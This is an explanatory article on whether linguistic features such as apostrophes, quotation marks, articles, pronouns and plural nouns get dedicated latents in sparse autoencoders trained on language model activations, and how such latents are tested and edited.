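# Which linguistic features have their own components in sparse decompositions of language models, and how cleanly they can be edited

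## What does it mean for a linguistic feature to have a component of its own?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The network represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of those numbers stand for which properties of the text. One of their main tools is the sparse decomposition, which rewrites the numbers as a sum of many components, only a few of them active at any one word. Some components are easy to interpret, such as one that is active on Arabic script and another that is active on long strings of DNA letters. A linguistic feature is any property of text, such as "contains a pronoun", "is inside quotation marks" or "is about medicine". It may or may not have a single component of its own, and saying what would count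 as having one requires some technical definitions.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

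The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. Each layer then adds its output to these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each token position, the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in a small model and can be tens of thousands wide in a large one. The stream's vector at one position and one layer is called an activation, and so is the vector of values inside an MLP layer.

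A single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, and the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. But inside an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. These coordinates are called neurons, and they would be the convenient place to look for linguistic features.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

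A few neurons correspond to one recognisable property, but in language models most seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it in a small network with five artificial features and two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four of them, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition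 is possible because, although only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. It causes interference, in which one feature being present looks like several others being slightly present. If features are rare, they are seldom present together, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors. According to the paper, it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

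Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is lower if the neuron is on for two of the features (ln 2, about 0.69) than if it is on for only one (¾ ln 3, about 0.82), even though the example involves no superposition.

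### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each member of the set is called a latent, and it has an activation value (how strongly it is present) and a direction (what it adds). There are usually many more latents than dimensions in the activation. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used up to 16 million for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

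The encoder comes first. It computes one score per latent from the activation $x$:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Row *i* of the matrix is in effect a template for latent *i*, and the score is high when $x$ matches it. An activation function then sets most scores to zero. There are several in use:

| Activation function | Value of latent *i* | Where the sparsity comes from |
|---|---|---|
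| ReLU | $\max(0,\pi_i)$ | a penalty on the summed activations during training |
| TopK | $\pi_i$ if it is among the *k* largest scores, otherwise 0 | the fixed number *k* |
| JumpReLU | $\pi_i$ if $\pi_i>\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and a penalty on the number of active latents |

Suppose four latents have scores of 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.2. ReLU leaves the first three active, two of them only weakly. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 3.0, as does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the biases by 0.4 would make ReLU remove the two weak activations as well, but it would also reduce the 3.0 to 2.6. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argue for JumpReLU on these grounds. With ReLU, a single bias determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly, so lowering it to remove false positives also causes the real activations to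 be underestimated.

The decoder adds the directions back up, each weighted by its latent's activation $z_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and $S$ penalizes using many latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight on $S$ as a trade-off, since a high value loses information and a low value gives latents that are harder to interpret. For ReLU SAEs, $S$ is normally the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. L1 depends on the size of the activations as well as how many there are, so it pushes every active latent towards zero. TopK SAEs need no penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs use L0, the number of active latents. (L0, averaged over tokens, is also the standard measure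 of how sparse any SAE is.) L0 changes in jumps and so has no slope for training to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

This loss does not measure grammar, meaning or the language model's predictions, so a low loss is weak evidence that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would be of no interest. Real SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. So if no latent for a linguistic feature is found, the model may still represent the feature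 in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct or in a combination of latents.

Older work had already shown that a good deal of grammar can be read from a model's whole activation, which is a much weaker property than having a latent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites results that a single linear transformation can recover a word's part of speech and the links between pronouns and their antecedents from the model's representation of the word. It also cites an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations.

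Researchers can also decompose a model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one activation into the next. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices (each the product of one column vector and one row vector). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They count a component as needed on a token if removing it would change the model's output, and a learned number between 0 and 1 estimates how much it is needed.

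### Three tests for a dedicated component

A linguistic feature has a component of its own when a single latent passes tests of specificity, sensitivity and downstream effect. Bricken and colleagues use these tests, and most later work uses some version of them. For a latent that is claimed to stand for pronouns, specificity (precision) is the share of the latent's active tokens that are pronouns, and sensitivity (recall) is the share of pronouns on which the latent is active. The test of downstream effect is causal. Setting the latent to zero (ablation) should make pronouns less likely in the output, and raising its value (enhancement) should make them more likely.

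Their Arabic-script latent is a good but imperfect example. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share depends heavily on the level of activation, rising from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. Recall is weaker. In a sample of Arabic text, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), and a different latent was active on exactly those five. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and an automatic score for Arabic script was 0.74. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a full stop. The SAE is not trained on the model's predictions, so the effect of ablation is evidence that the model uses the direction, and that the SAE has not merely picked up a pattern in the data.

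The tests are independent of each other. The following numbers are invented, for a text of 1,000 tokens of which 50 are pronouns:

| Latent | Active on pronouns | Active on other tokens | Precision | Recall | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | pronouns become rarer |
| B | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | only "she" becomes rarer |
| C | 50 | 450 | 0.10 | 1.00 | all function words become rarer |
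| D | 47 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | none |

Only A is a dedicated component for pronouns. B is a good latent for the word "she", but every token it activates on is a pronoun, so anyone who looked only at those tokens could easily mistake it for a pronoun latent. C activates on every pronoun because it activates on half the text. D detects pronouns well, but either the model doesn't use it or another component can take its place.

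Gao and colleagues apply "precision" and "recall" to the explanation of a latent, not to the latent itself. They discuss a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word *stop*" has good recall, because it covers all the latent's active tokens, but poor precision, because it covers many others too. The results are reversed if the latent is treated as a detector of the word "stop", since it then has high precision and poor recall.

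### Sufficiency and necessity on paired sentences

Another drawback of testing on ordinary text is that linguistic features often occur together. A passage with quotation marks probably also contains "said". In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) address this with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in whether the linguistic feature is present. They wrote 50 pairs for each of 145 features in English and Chinese and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

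For each latent they record whether it is on in the sentence with the feature ($Z^{(1)}$) and in the sentence without it ($Z^{(0)}$). "On" means at or above the latent's median activation over the whole corpus. (For a latent that is silent on more than half the corpus the median is zero, and then even a silent latent counts as on unless one makes the comparison strict.) The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature turns the latent on, and the probability of necessity is the chance that removing it turns the latent off:

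$$PS = P\big(Z^{(1)}=1 \mid Z^{(0)}=0\big), \qquad PN = P\big(Z^{(0)}=0 \mid Z^{(1)}=1\big)$$

Say that over 50 pairs a latent is on only in the sentence with the feature 34 times, off in both sentences 9 times, on in both 5 times, and on only in the wrong sentence twice. Then *PS* is 34 out of 43, or 0.79, and *PN* is 34 out of 39, or 0.87. Jing and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

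$$\frac{2 \times 0.79 \times 0.87}{0.79 + 0.87} \approx 0.83$$

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a latent that does well on only one of the two measures. With a sufficiency of 1.0 and a necessity of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, whereas the harmonic mean is 0.18. The values 0.79 and 0.87 are the averages that Jing and colleagues report for English syntax. Their combined score for that group is 0.82, rather than the 0.83 these averages would give, because they compute the harmonic mean for each latent before averaging.

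These scores isolate the feature better than precision and recall on ordinary text, but they test fewer contexts. A latent can have perfect necessity on the pairs and still be active on many things the pairs don't contain. Jing and colleagues also select latents by the same score they report, which probably inflates the results with 50 pairs per feature. Despite the scores' causal names, they are measured by changing only the text, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether the latent affects the output.

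### Form and use

In "Mary told Anna that she had won", the token "she" is the same whoever won. The token's identity enters the residual stream with the embedding, and Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. A latent can therefore reach near-perfect precision and recall on "she" by matching one embedding, with no grammar involved, so passing that test doesn't show that the latent represents whom "she" refers to. Information about the referent has to come from elsewhere in the text, through attention.

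Jing and colleagues give a small demonstration of this, using a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. The pronoun does not activate the latent for the thing it refers to at layer 6, but it does at layer 15, where the latent for "apple" is active on a token that is not the word "apple". That activation is a false positive if the latent is scored by form, but correct if it is scored by use. Since this is only one sentence, it shows that this can happen but not how often. Form and use can also differ for punctuation. An apostrophe and a closing single quotation mark can be the same character, and a word can be inside quotation marks without carrying a mark itself.

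### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that grammatical and functional features, such as pronouns, punctuation and quotation marks, have dedicated components, while semantic topics are spread features, which one can read or change only through many components together. Evidence against the claim would include a pronoun feature whose best latent has poor recall or no effect on the output, or a single latent for medicine that passes all three tests.

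Theory gives conflicting predictions about whether common features are more likely than rare ones to get their own components. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, important features that are present most of the time get a dimension to themselves, which should favour commas and pronouns over topics such as medicine. The SAE's sparsity penalty favours rarer features, because a latent that is active on 10% of tokens adds a hundred times as much to an L0 penalty as one that is active on 0.1%. A large SAE can also replace a broad latent with several narrow ones (feature splitting) or let a specific latent take over some of a general one's cases (feature absorption). In a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and that these tended to be harder to interpret. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features,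 Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that frequent latents are a real part of the model's computation. It also finds that they are structural in the early layers, semantic in the middle ones and related to the output in the last, so a comparison of grammar with topics could give different results at different layers.

How researchers pick components could also bias the result. Some methods learn a sparse mask, which assigns each component a number from 0 to 1 for how much of it to keep. If these methods tend to select components that are sharply on or off, grammar may look more isolated than it is.

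## Do punctuation marks, quotation marks and function words have components of their own?

Punctuation marks and short function words such as "the" are the easiest case for the hypothesis that linguistic features have their own components. Most of them are single tokens, so their identity is in the residual stream from the embedding onwards, and they appear often in SAE training data. Researchers have found latents that are active on one such token, but mostly by looking for them, and the best-studied latents cover only some of the token's uses.

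### The apostrophe latents

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported some of the earliest examples of such components. They trained ReLU SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They describe separate latents as active only on apostrophes, only on full stops, only on the word "the" and only on newline characters.

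"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" examines one apostrophe latent, number 556, in detail. A histogram shows that most of the tokens that activate it are apostrophes, especially at higher activations, but that other punctuation marks also activate it at lower levels. Saying that the latent activates only on apostrophes is therefore a slight overstatement. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues had the same pattern, with precision rising as the activation rose.

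Latent 556 is still much cleaner than any single coordinate of the residual stream. The coordinate that best represents apostrophes also has many of them among its highest activations, but few in its middle and lower range. Latent 556 reads from this coordinate but gives more weight to nine others, none of which has apostrophes among its top activations.

To test the latent's effect on the output, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the activation along its direction just enough to switch the latent off. The prediction that fell most was "s", which follows an apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". Around 12,000 other predictions also fell, most presumably by very little, since the published chart omits drops below 0.1 in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability).

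Latent 556 is not active on all apostrophes. A second latent responds to the apostrophe in "I'll", "we'll" and "they'll", and a third to the one in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't". A fourth responds to the apostrophe after "O" and predicts "O'Brien" and "O'clock". Cunningham and colleagues found it while searching for latent 556. They gave the model a sentence ending in "Dave" and an apostrophe, and ranked the latents by how active they were on the apostrophe. The top latent mainly read from an outlier coordinate of the residual stream, the "O" latent came second, and latent 556 came third.

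So the SAE divides apostrophes by context, and the contexts differ in what comes next. This division makes sense for a model that predicts the next token, because knowing only that the current token is an apostrophe barely helps predict whether "s", "ll" or "Brien" will follow. On the three tests, latent 556 has good specificity when strongly active and a clear downstream effect, but it fails on sensitivity if the linguistic feature is "apostrophe". It might pass if the feature is "apostrophe before *s*", but the paper gives no recall figure for that either.

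These are also hand-picked examples. The histogram method only works for latents that are active on a small set of tokens, which are the ones most likely to look clean. The same paper has a less selective sample, the first five latents of an SAE on layer 1, in arbitrary order. GPT-4 wrote a description of each, and GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values:

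| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| The digit 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The two character-based descriptions score best, which fits the hypothesis. But five latents are far too few to rely on, and none of them is for punctuation.

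### Quotation marks and open quotations

There are two things a latent could represent about quotation marks. It could be active on the mark itself, or on all the text between an opening mark and its closing one. An idealised pair of latents would behave like this, with 1 for active:

| | She | said | " | I | am | late | " | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for the mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
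| Latent for an open quotation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A component that responds to quotation marks themselves could work from the embedding alone. Tracking whether text is inside a quotation requires attention to carry information forward from the opening mark, which the model needs to predict when the quotation will close. Straight opening and closing marks are identical, so the token alone doesn't show which one it is.

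Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that is active on text inside quotation marks, especially inside two nested sets. It makes the model more likely to predict tokens that close a quotation, including single tokens that close two sets at once. This makes it a good candidate for a component that tracks whether a quotation is open, not just the quotation mark itself. The researchers list it among the interesting latents they "stumbled upon", and they don't report how much quoted text it covers or whether other latents do the same job.

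Brackets have a similar latent, and Cunningham and colleagues traced what activates it. In the last layer of their model, a latent is active on text inside parentheses, and its direction mostly raises versions of the closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which it was at more than half its maximum, ablated each latent of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those latents by how far the parenthesis latent fell. They could then repeat the procedure on the layers before. By their account, the earlier layers pick up the various situations that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. A linguistic feature can therefore have one component in the last layer and depend on several in the layers before it. (Models trained with very sparse weights have a small circuit for closing quotation marks, which belongs with the decomposition of weights.)

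Another latent in GPT-2 small, latent 6741 at layer 4, has misleading labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, gives it two automatic descriptions, "phrases related to titles or names with quotation marks" and "punctuation marks, particularly quotation marks". The latent is active on 0.073% of tokens, or about one in 1,400, which is probably too few to include every quotation mark in web text. The words it makes more likely include "implying", "referring", "aka", "meaning" and "namely". These words explain a quoted term after the quotation ends, so the latent probably stands for something like "a term that the text is about to explain". This is a guess based only on the latent's effect on the output, since the entry lists no text on which it is active.

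### How common single-token latents are

Examples don't show what share of an SAE's latents behave in this way. Gao and colleagues give a rough count for GPT-2 small, based on the effective number of tokens that each latent responds to. For latent *i*, let $a_{i,v}$ be its average squared activation on vocabulary token *v*, rescaled so that the values for all tokens sum to one. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

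$$m_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_v a_{i,v}\,\log a_{i,v}\Big)$$

A latent that is equally active on *k* tokens has an effective number of tokens of *k*. If 90% of a latent's total activation is on the apostrophe and 10% is on one other mark, the effective number is about 1.4. Gao and colleagues found that about a quarter of the latents formed a loose cluster that read mostly from the same quarter of the residual stream's dimensions. All the latents in this cluster had effective numbers below 100, while some in the larger cluster reached 1,000.

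This measure is systematic but limited. A latent with an effective number of 80 is hardly a single-token latent, and the measure counts a latent for one rare noun the same as one for commas. It also ignores recall, so each of the four apostrophe latents would have a low effective number even though none of them covers apostrophes in general.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) manually examined thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, from several models and layers, to design a compact notation for describing them. The notation needed one category for latents that respond to exact strings (such as the preposition "on"), one for all the forms of a word and one for whole fields of meaning, plus a way to restrict any of these to a context. In automated tests on 100 latents per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, descriptions in this notation were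 about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English.

In one of their comparisons, an automatic English description of a latent was the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference" often associated with events, while the description in the notation was just the string "54". If English descriptions often add meaning in this way, a count based on them would understate how many latents respond to surface marks.

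### Whole parts of speech

A latent for "the" is not yet a latent for articles, which would have to be active on "a" and "an" as well. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested whether latents match whole parts of speech. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar, and then trained several kinds of SAE, each with 256 latents, on its middle activations. They scored each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. (The invented latent for "she" in the earlier example, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.24, would have an F1 of 0.39 as a pronoun latent.)

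The best latents of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had F1 scores below 1, and the sparsity level that gave the best result varied by part of speech. The best latents of a new design, SpaDE, reached an F1 of 1.

Hindupur and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever the match with its template exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for one part of speech lie between those for others, no single flat boundary can separate them from the rest. In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could.

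SpaDE instead gives each latent a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activations, and scores the latent by its distance from the activation $x$:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert x-w_i\rVert_2^2\big)$$

Sparsemax converts the scores of all the latents into non-negative numbers that sum to one, and sets the lowest to exactly zero. For example, three latents with scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2.0 get 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A latent is therefore active only near its prototype, in a region that can have a more flexible shape.

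The comparison, if anything, favoured the older designs, since the researchers reported those designs' best results over a range of settings but kept SpaDE's sparsity setting fixed. It is good evidence that a part of speech can lack a clean latent because of the type of SAE and not because the language model mixes it up with others. It is much weaker evidence about English, because the transformer was tiny and the grammar was artificial. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised latents when the sparsity is too strong, which would bring back the apostrophe problem.

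### Dense latents and the structure of text

Some structural information, such as how far the current sentence has run, is relevant at every token, so a latent for it could hardly be sparse. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these are just a by-product of training, they removed the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect.

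They then looked for latents that track position. Over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, they correlated the activation along each dense latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the passage, and counted any correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 as a match. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole passage occur throughout the model. Gao and colleagues had already found that the two densest latents in every SAE they examined at layer 8 of GPT-2 small track position. One is more active later in the passage and is active on about 40% of tokens, and the other is more active earlier and is active on about 35%.

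The paragraph latents respond to more than the newline character. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines as formatting, the latent they tested behaved as before, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks. The model may therefore have a sparse latent for the newline token and a dense one for the structure that newlines usually mark.

Dense latents correspond less well to individual parts of speech than to a broad group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues ran about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, American English text with a part-of-speech tag on each word, through the model. They measured how well each tag predicts whether a latent is active, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. The broad group had an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Articles, prepositions, conjunctions and function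 words as a group had lower AUCs. In layer 2, one latent is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and another, pointing in nearly the opposite direction, is active on proper nouns and on words like "the", "in" and "a".

The low scores for articles and conjunctions are weak evidence that these classes lack latents of their own, because the test included only latents active on more than 10% of tokens. For a yes-or-no tag, the AUC is the average of the share of the latent's active tokens that have the tag and the share of its inactive tokens that don't. If conjunctions make up 4% of a text and a latent is active on 20% of the tokens, including every conjunction, the two shares are 0.2 and 1, so the AUC is only 0.6. A latent dedicated to such a small class would be active on fewer tokens, so this test would have left it out.

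In the last layers, many dense latents are unrelated to grammar. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that raise or lower the predictions for words starting with a particular letter. Of these, 21 are dense, which is a fifth of all the dense latents at that layer. Sun and colleagues' categories cover less than half of the dense latents in the model, so the rest may include other structural latents.

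### One latent, several or a dense one

The answer differs from class to class, and so does the quality of the evidence:

| Class | Latents found | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophes | Several, divided by context | Hand search in one small model |
| Full stops and newlines | One latent shown for each token, plus dense latents for position in the sentence or paragraph | Hand-picked for the tokens, systematic for position |
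| Quotation marks | One for text inside quotation marks, and one that seems to be for quoted terms | Two single examples |
| Articles | One for "the", and none shown for the whole class | Hand-picked for "the", systematic for the class but only among dense latents |
| Conjunctions | None shown in natural text | Systematic, but only among dense latents |

The entries with one latent are the least certain, because one example can't rule out further latents for the same token. The apostrophe also seemed to have only one latent until the researchers checked which apostrophes it missed. None of these studies ran the fuller test of scoring every latent of an SAE, sparse or dense, against each class in a tagged corpus of natural text. Even a high score on that test wouldn't show that the model needs the latent. That would take ablation experiments on many latents.

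## Are pronouns, grammatical number and sentence constructions isolated in the same way?

Abstract grammar is a harder test than punctuation because no single token corresponds to it. English marks the plural on thousands of nouns, the passive depends on how words are arranged, and "she" and "they" are both pronouns but have different embeddings. A latent for one of these categories has to respond to something many words share, or to information that attention brings in from the rest of the sentence.

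Researchers have found latents that closely match many grammatical categories. But a category often has several latents, some of which divide it by meaning. For subject-verb agreement, the model's ordinary neurons give about as compact an account as SAE latents do.

### A search across 145 linguistic features

Jing and colleagues ran the broadest search, covering 99 English and 46 Chinese linguistic features taken from textbooks. They sorted the features into morphology (the forms of words), syntax (how words are arranged), semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (use in context). For each feature, they wrote five minimal pairs by hand, used a language model to expand the set to 50, and edited the results. One pair for "be" as a linking verb is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

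Some pairs are less clean. The guidelines require both sentences to be grammatical, but "He was able to stabilize the situation" is paired with the ungrammatical "He was able to stable the situation". This pair is meant to isolate the suffix "-ize", but a latent for verbs in general would also distinguish the two sentences, since "stable" is not a verb here.

The researchers ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate SAE for each of its 32 layers, and then narrowed down the latents in each layer:

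1. They averaged the difference in each latent's activation between the two sentences of a pair, and kept the quarter of latents with the largest differences in either direction.
2. They ranked these by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, and kept the top ten.
3. They gave GPT-4o the activations of these ten on the sentences, and it picked out the latents that seemed to represent the linguistic feature.
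4. They averaged the scores of the latents that passed, using only the best three if there were more.

Three linguists checked GPT-4o's judgements on 290 candidate latents. GPT-4o accepted 130 and the linguists 121, and they agreed on 279 (96%). The linguists were stricter, rejecting ten latents that GPT-4o had accepted and accepting only one that it had rejected, although Jing and colleagues describe them as more lenient. Both rejected more than half of the candidates, so if the sample is typical, a latent can rank among the ten best for a linguistic feature and still not represent it.

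The latents for three linguistic features were also tested on sentences with related features. The past-tense latent was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 320 sentences with the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". The latent for intransitive verbs (verbs without an object) was active on 74 of 80 sentences with such a verb, and on none with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs. These results are impressive, but the past-tense controls are fairly easy because they don't include past participles, as in "the door was opened", which often look exactly like past-tense verbs.

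### Scores for grammar and meaning

The average harmonic means for each domain were:

| Domain | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Syntax has the highest score in both languages, as the hypothesis predicts. Its lead over semantics is 0.12 in Chinese but only 0.04 in English, and the averages come without any measure of how much individual linguistic features vary. Morphology is a bigger problem for the hypothesis because it has the lowest score in both languages, even though it includes clearly grammatical features such as plural nouns and the past tense.

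The scores are also weak evidence about topics such as medicine. The semantic features include simile and causality, but also the future, the present progressive and the past perfect, which many people would call grammar. Some features, such as the passive voice, come under both syntax and semantics. The small gap in English therefore can't show that topics are as isolated as grammar.

Since the researchers selected latents by score, the averages describe only the best ones. A high average also doesn't mean that there is only one good latent. At layer 26, for example, simile and politeness each have four. (Jing and colleagues also changed some of the latents to see how the output responded, but that is a separate test.)

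### Early and late layers

To see where in the model these latents are active, Jing and colleagues ran 50 English sentences through it and compared the active latents in each layer with the ones they had already identified. They describe four stages:

| Layers | Most prominent linguistic features (examples) |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Past tense, plural nouns, possessives, linking verbs, passive voice |
| 3–8 | Relative clauses, omitted words, inverted word order, cleft sentences ("it was Anna who won") |
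| 9–16 | Questions, the subjunctive, discourse markers, politeness |
| 17–31 | Personification, metaphor, imperatives |

The stages overlap a good deal. Metaphor is prominent in layers 3–8 as well as in the last stage, coordination appears in both middle stages, and politeness appears in both later stages. Many constructions seem to have latents earlier than figures of speech do. But the table lists only the ten most prominent linguistic features of each stage, so a construction missing from a stage's list may still have latents there.

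Pronoun features differ by layer. Features for anaphors, expressions that refer back to something, are among the most prominent in layers 0–2. In the earlier example with "apple", the latent for the referent becomes active on the pronoun only somewhere between layers 6 and 15. This fits with the model representing a pronoun's form first and its referent later.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied the choice between "he" and "she" without an SAE. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

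$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The directions $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each piece. Applying this decomposition to the matrices of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) gives the directions that the head reads from and writes to. The researchers found the directions associated with gender, replaced the values along them with the averages for the opposite gender, and scaled them up. This reliably reversed the model's choice of pronoun.

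The edit in *Beyond Components* changes all the gender directions together, and partial swaps produced partial shifts, so gender seems to occupy a few directions that add up rather than a single one. The flip rate counts only cases in which the model originally predicted "he" or "she", so it doesn't measure how often the edit affects other predictions. Neither this experiment nor the one with "apple" tests whether a single latent covers pronouns as a class.

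### Plural nouns and their verbs

Grammatical number has the most detailed evidence. After "The men in the park", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", so information about "men" has to reach the last word. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how this information gets there, mainly in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the embeddings and on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP layers, not on the residual stream that sums them.

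They measured the effect on 367 verbs, because a single pair such as "is" and "are" could also reflect features other than number, like the present progressive. For each verb, they took the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's. They combined these into one score, *B*, which gives more weight to likely verbs and penalises edits that disturb other predictions. A high *B* means the model favours singular verbs.

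To test a latent, they took its value on the subject noun in the singular sentence and inserted it into the matching plural sentence. The strength of the latent is how far this moves the score towards that of the singular sentence:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{edited plural}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

Suppose *B* is 1 for the singular sentence and −1 for the plural one, and the edit raises the plural sentence's *B* to 0.1. The edit closes 1.1 of the gap of 2, so its strength is 0.55. The reverse edit measures how well the latent makes a singular sentence plural.

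The following table counts the embedding latents with a strength above 0.2 in either direction:

| Sentence (the subject of the missing verb is in bold) | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The **men** in the park … | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| The **men** that the dog sees … | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| The man that the **dogs** … | 7 | 2 | 3 |

In Pythia-70M, still more latents mark plural nouns without affecting the verb, although Solinsky and Pakhomov give no total. A search based only on which nouns activate a latent would therefore find many latents that are irrelevant to agreement.

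The plural latents also differ in which nouns they respond to. One responds most strongly to people and organisations ("children", "workers", "companies"), another to objects ("lamps", "batteries", "screws"), and a third to art, learning and religion ("songs", "textbooks", "saints"). This complicates the claim that grammar is isolated and meaning is spread out, because the plural is divided among latents by meaning.

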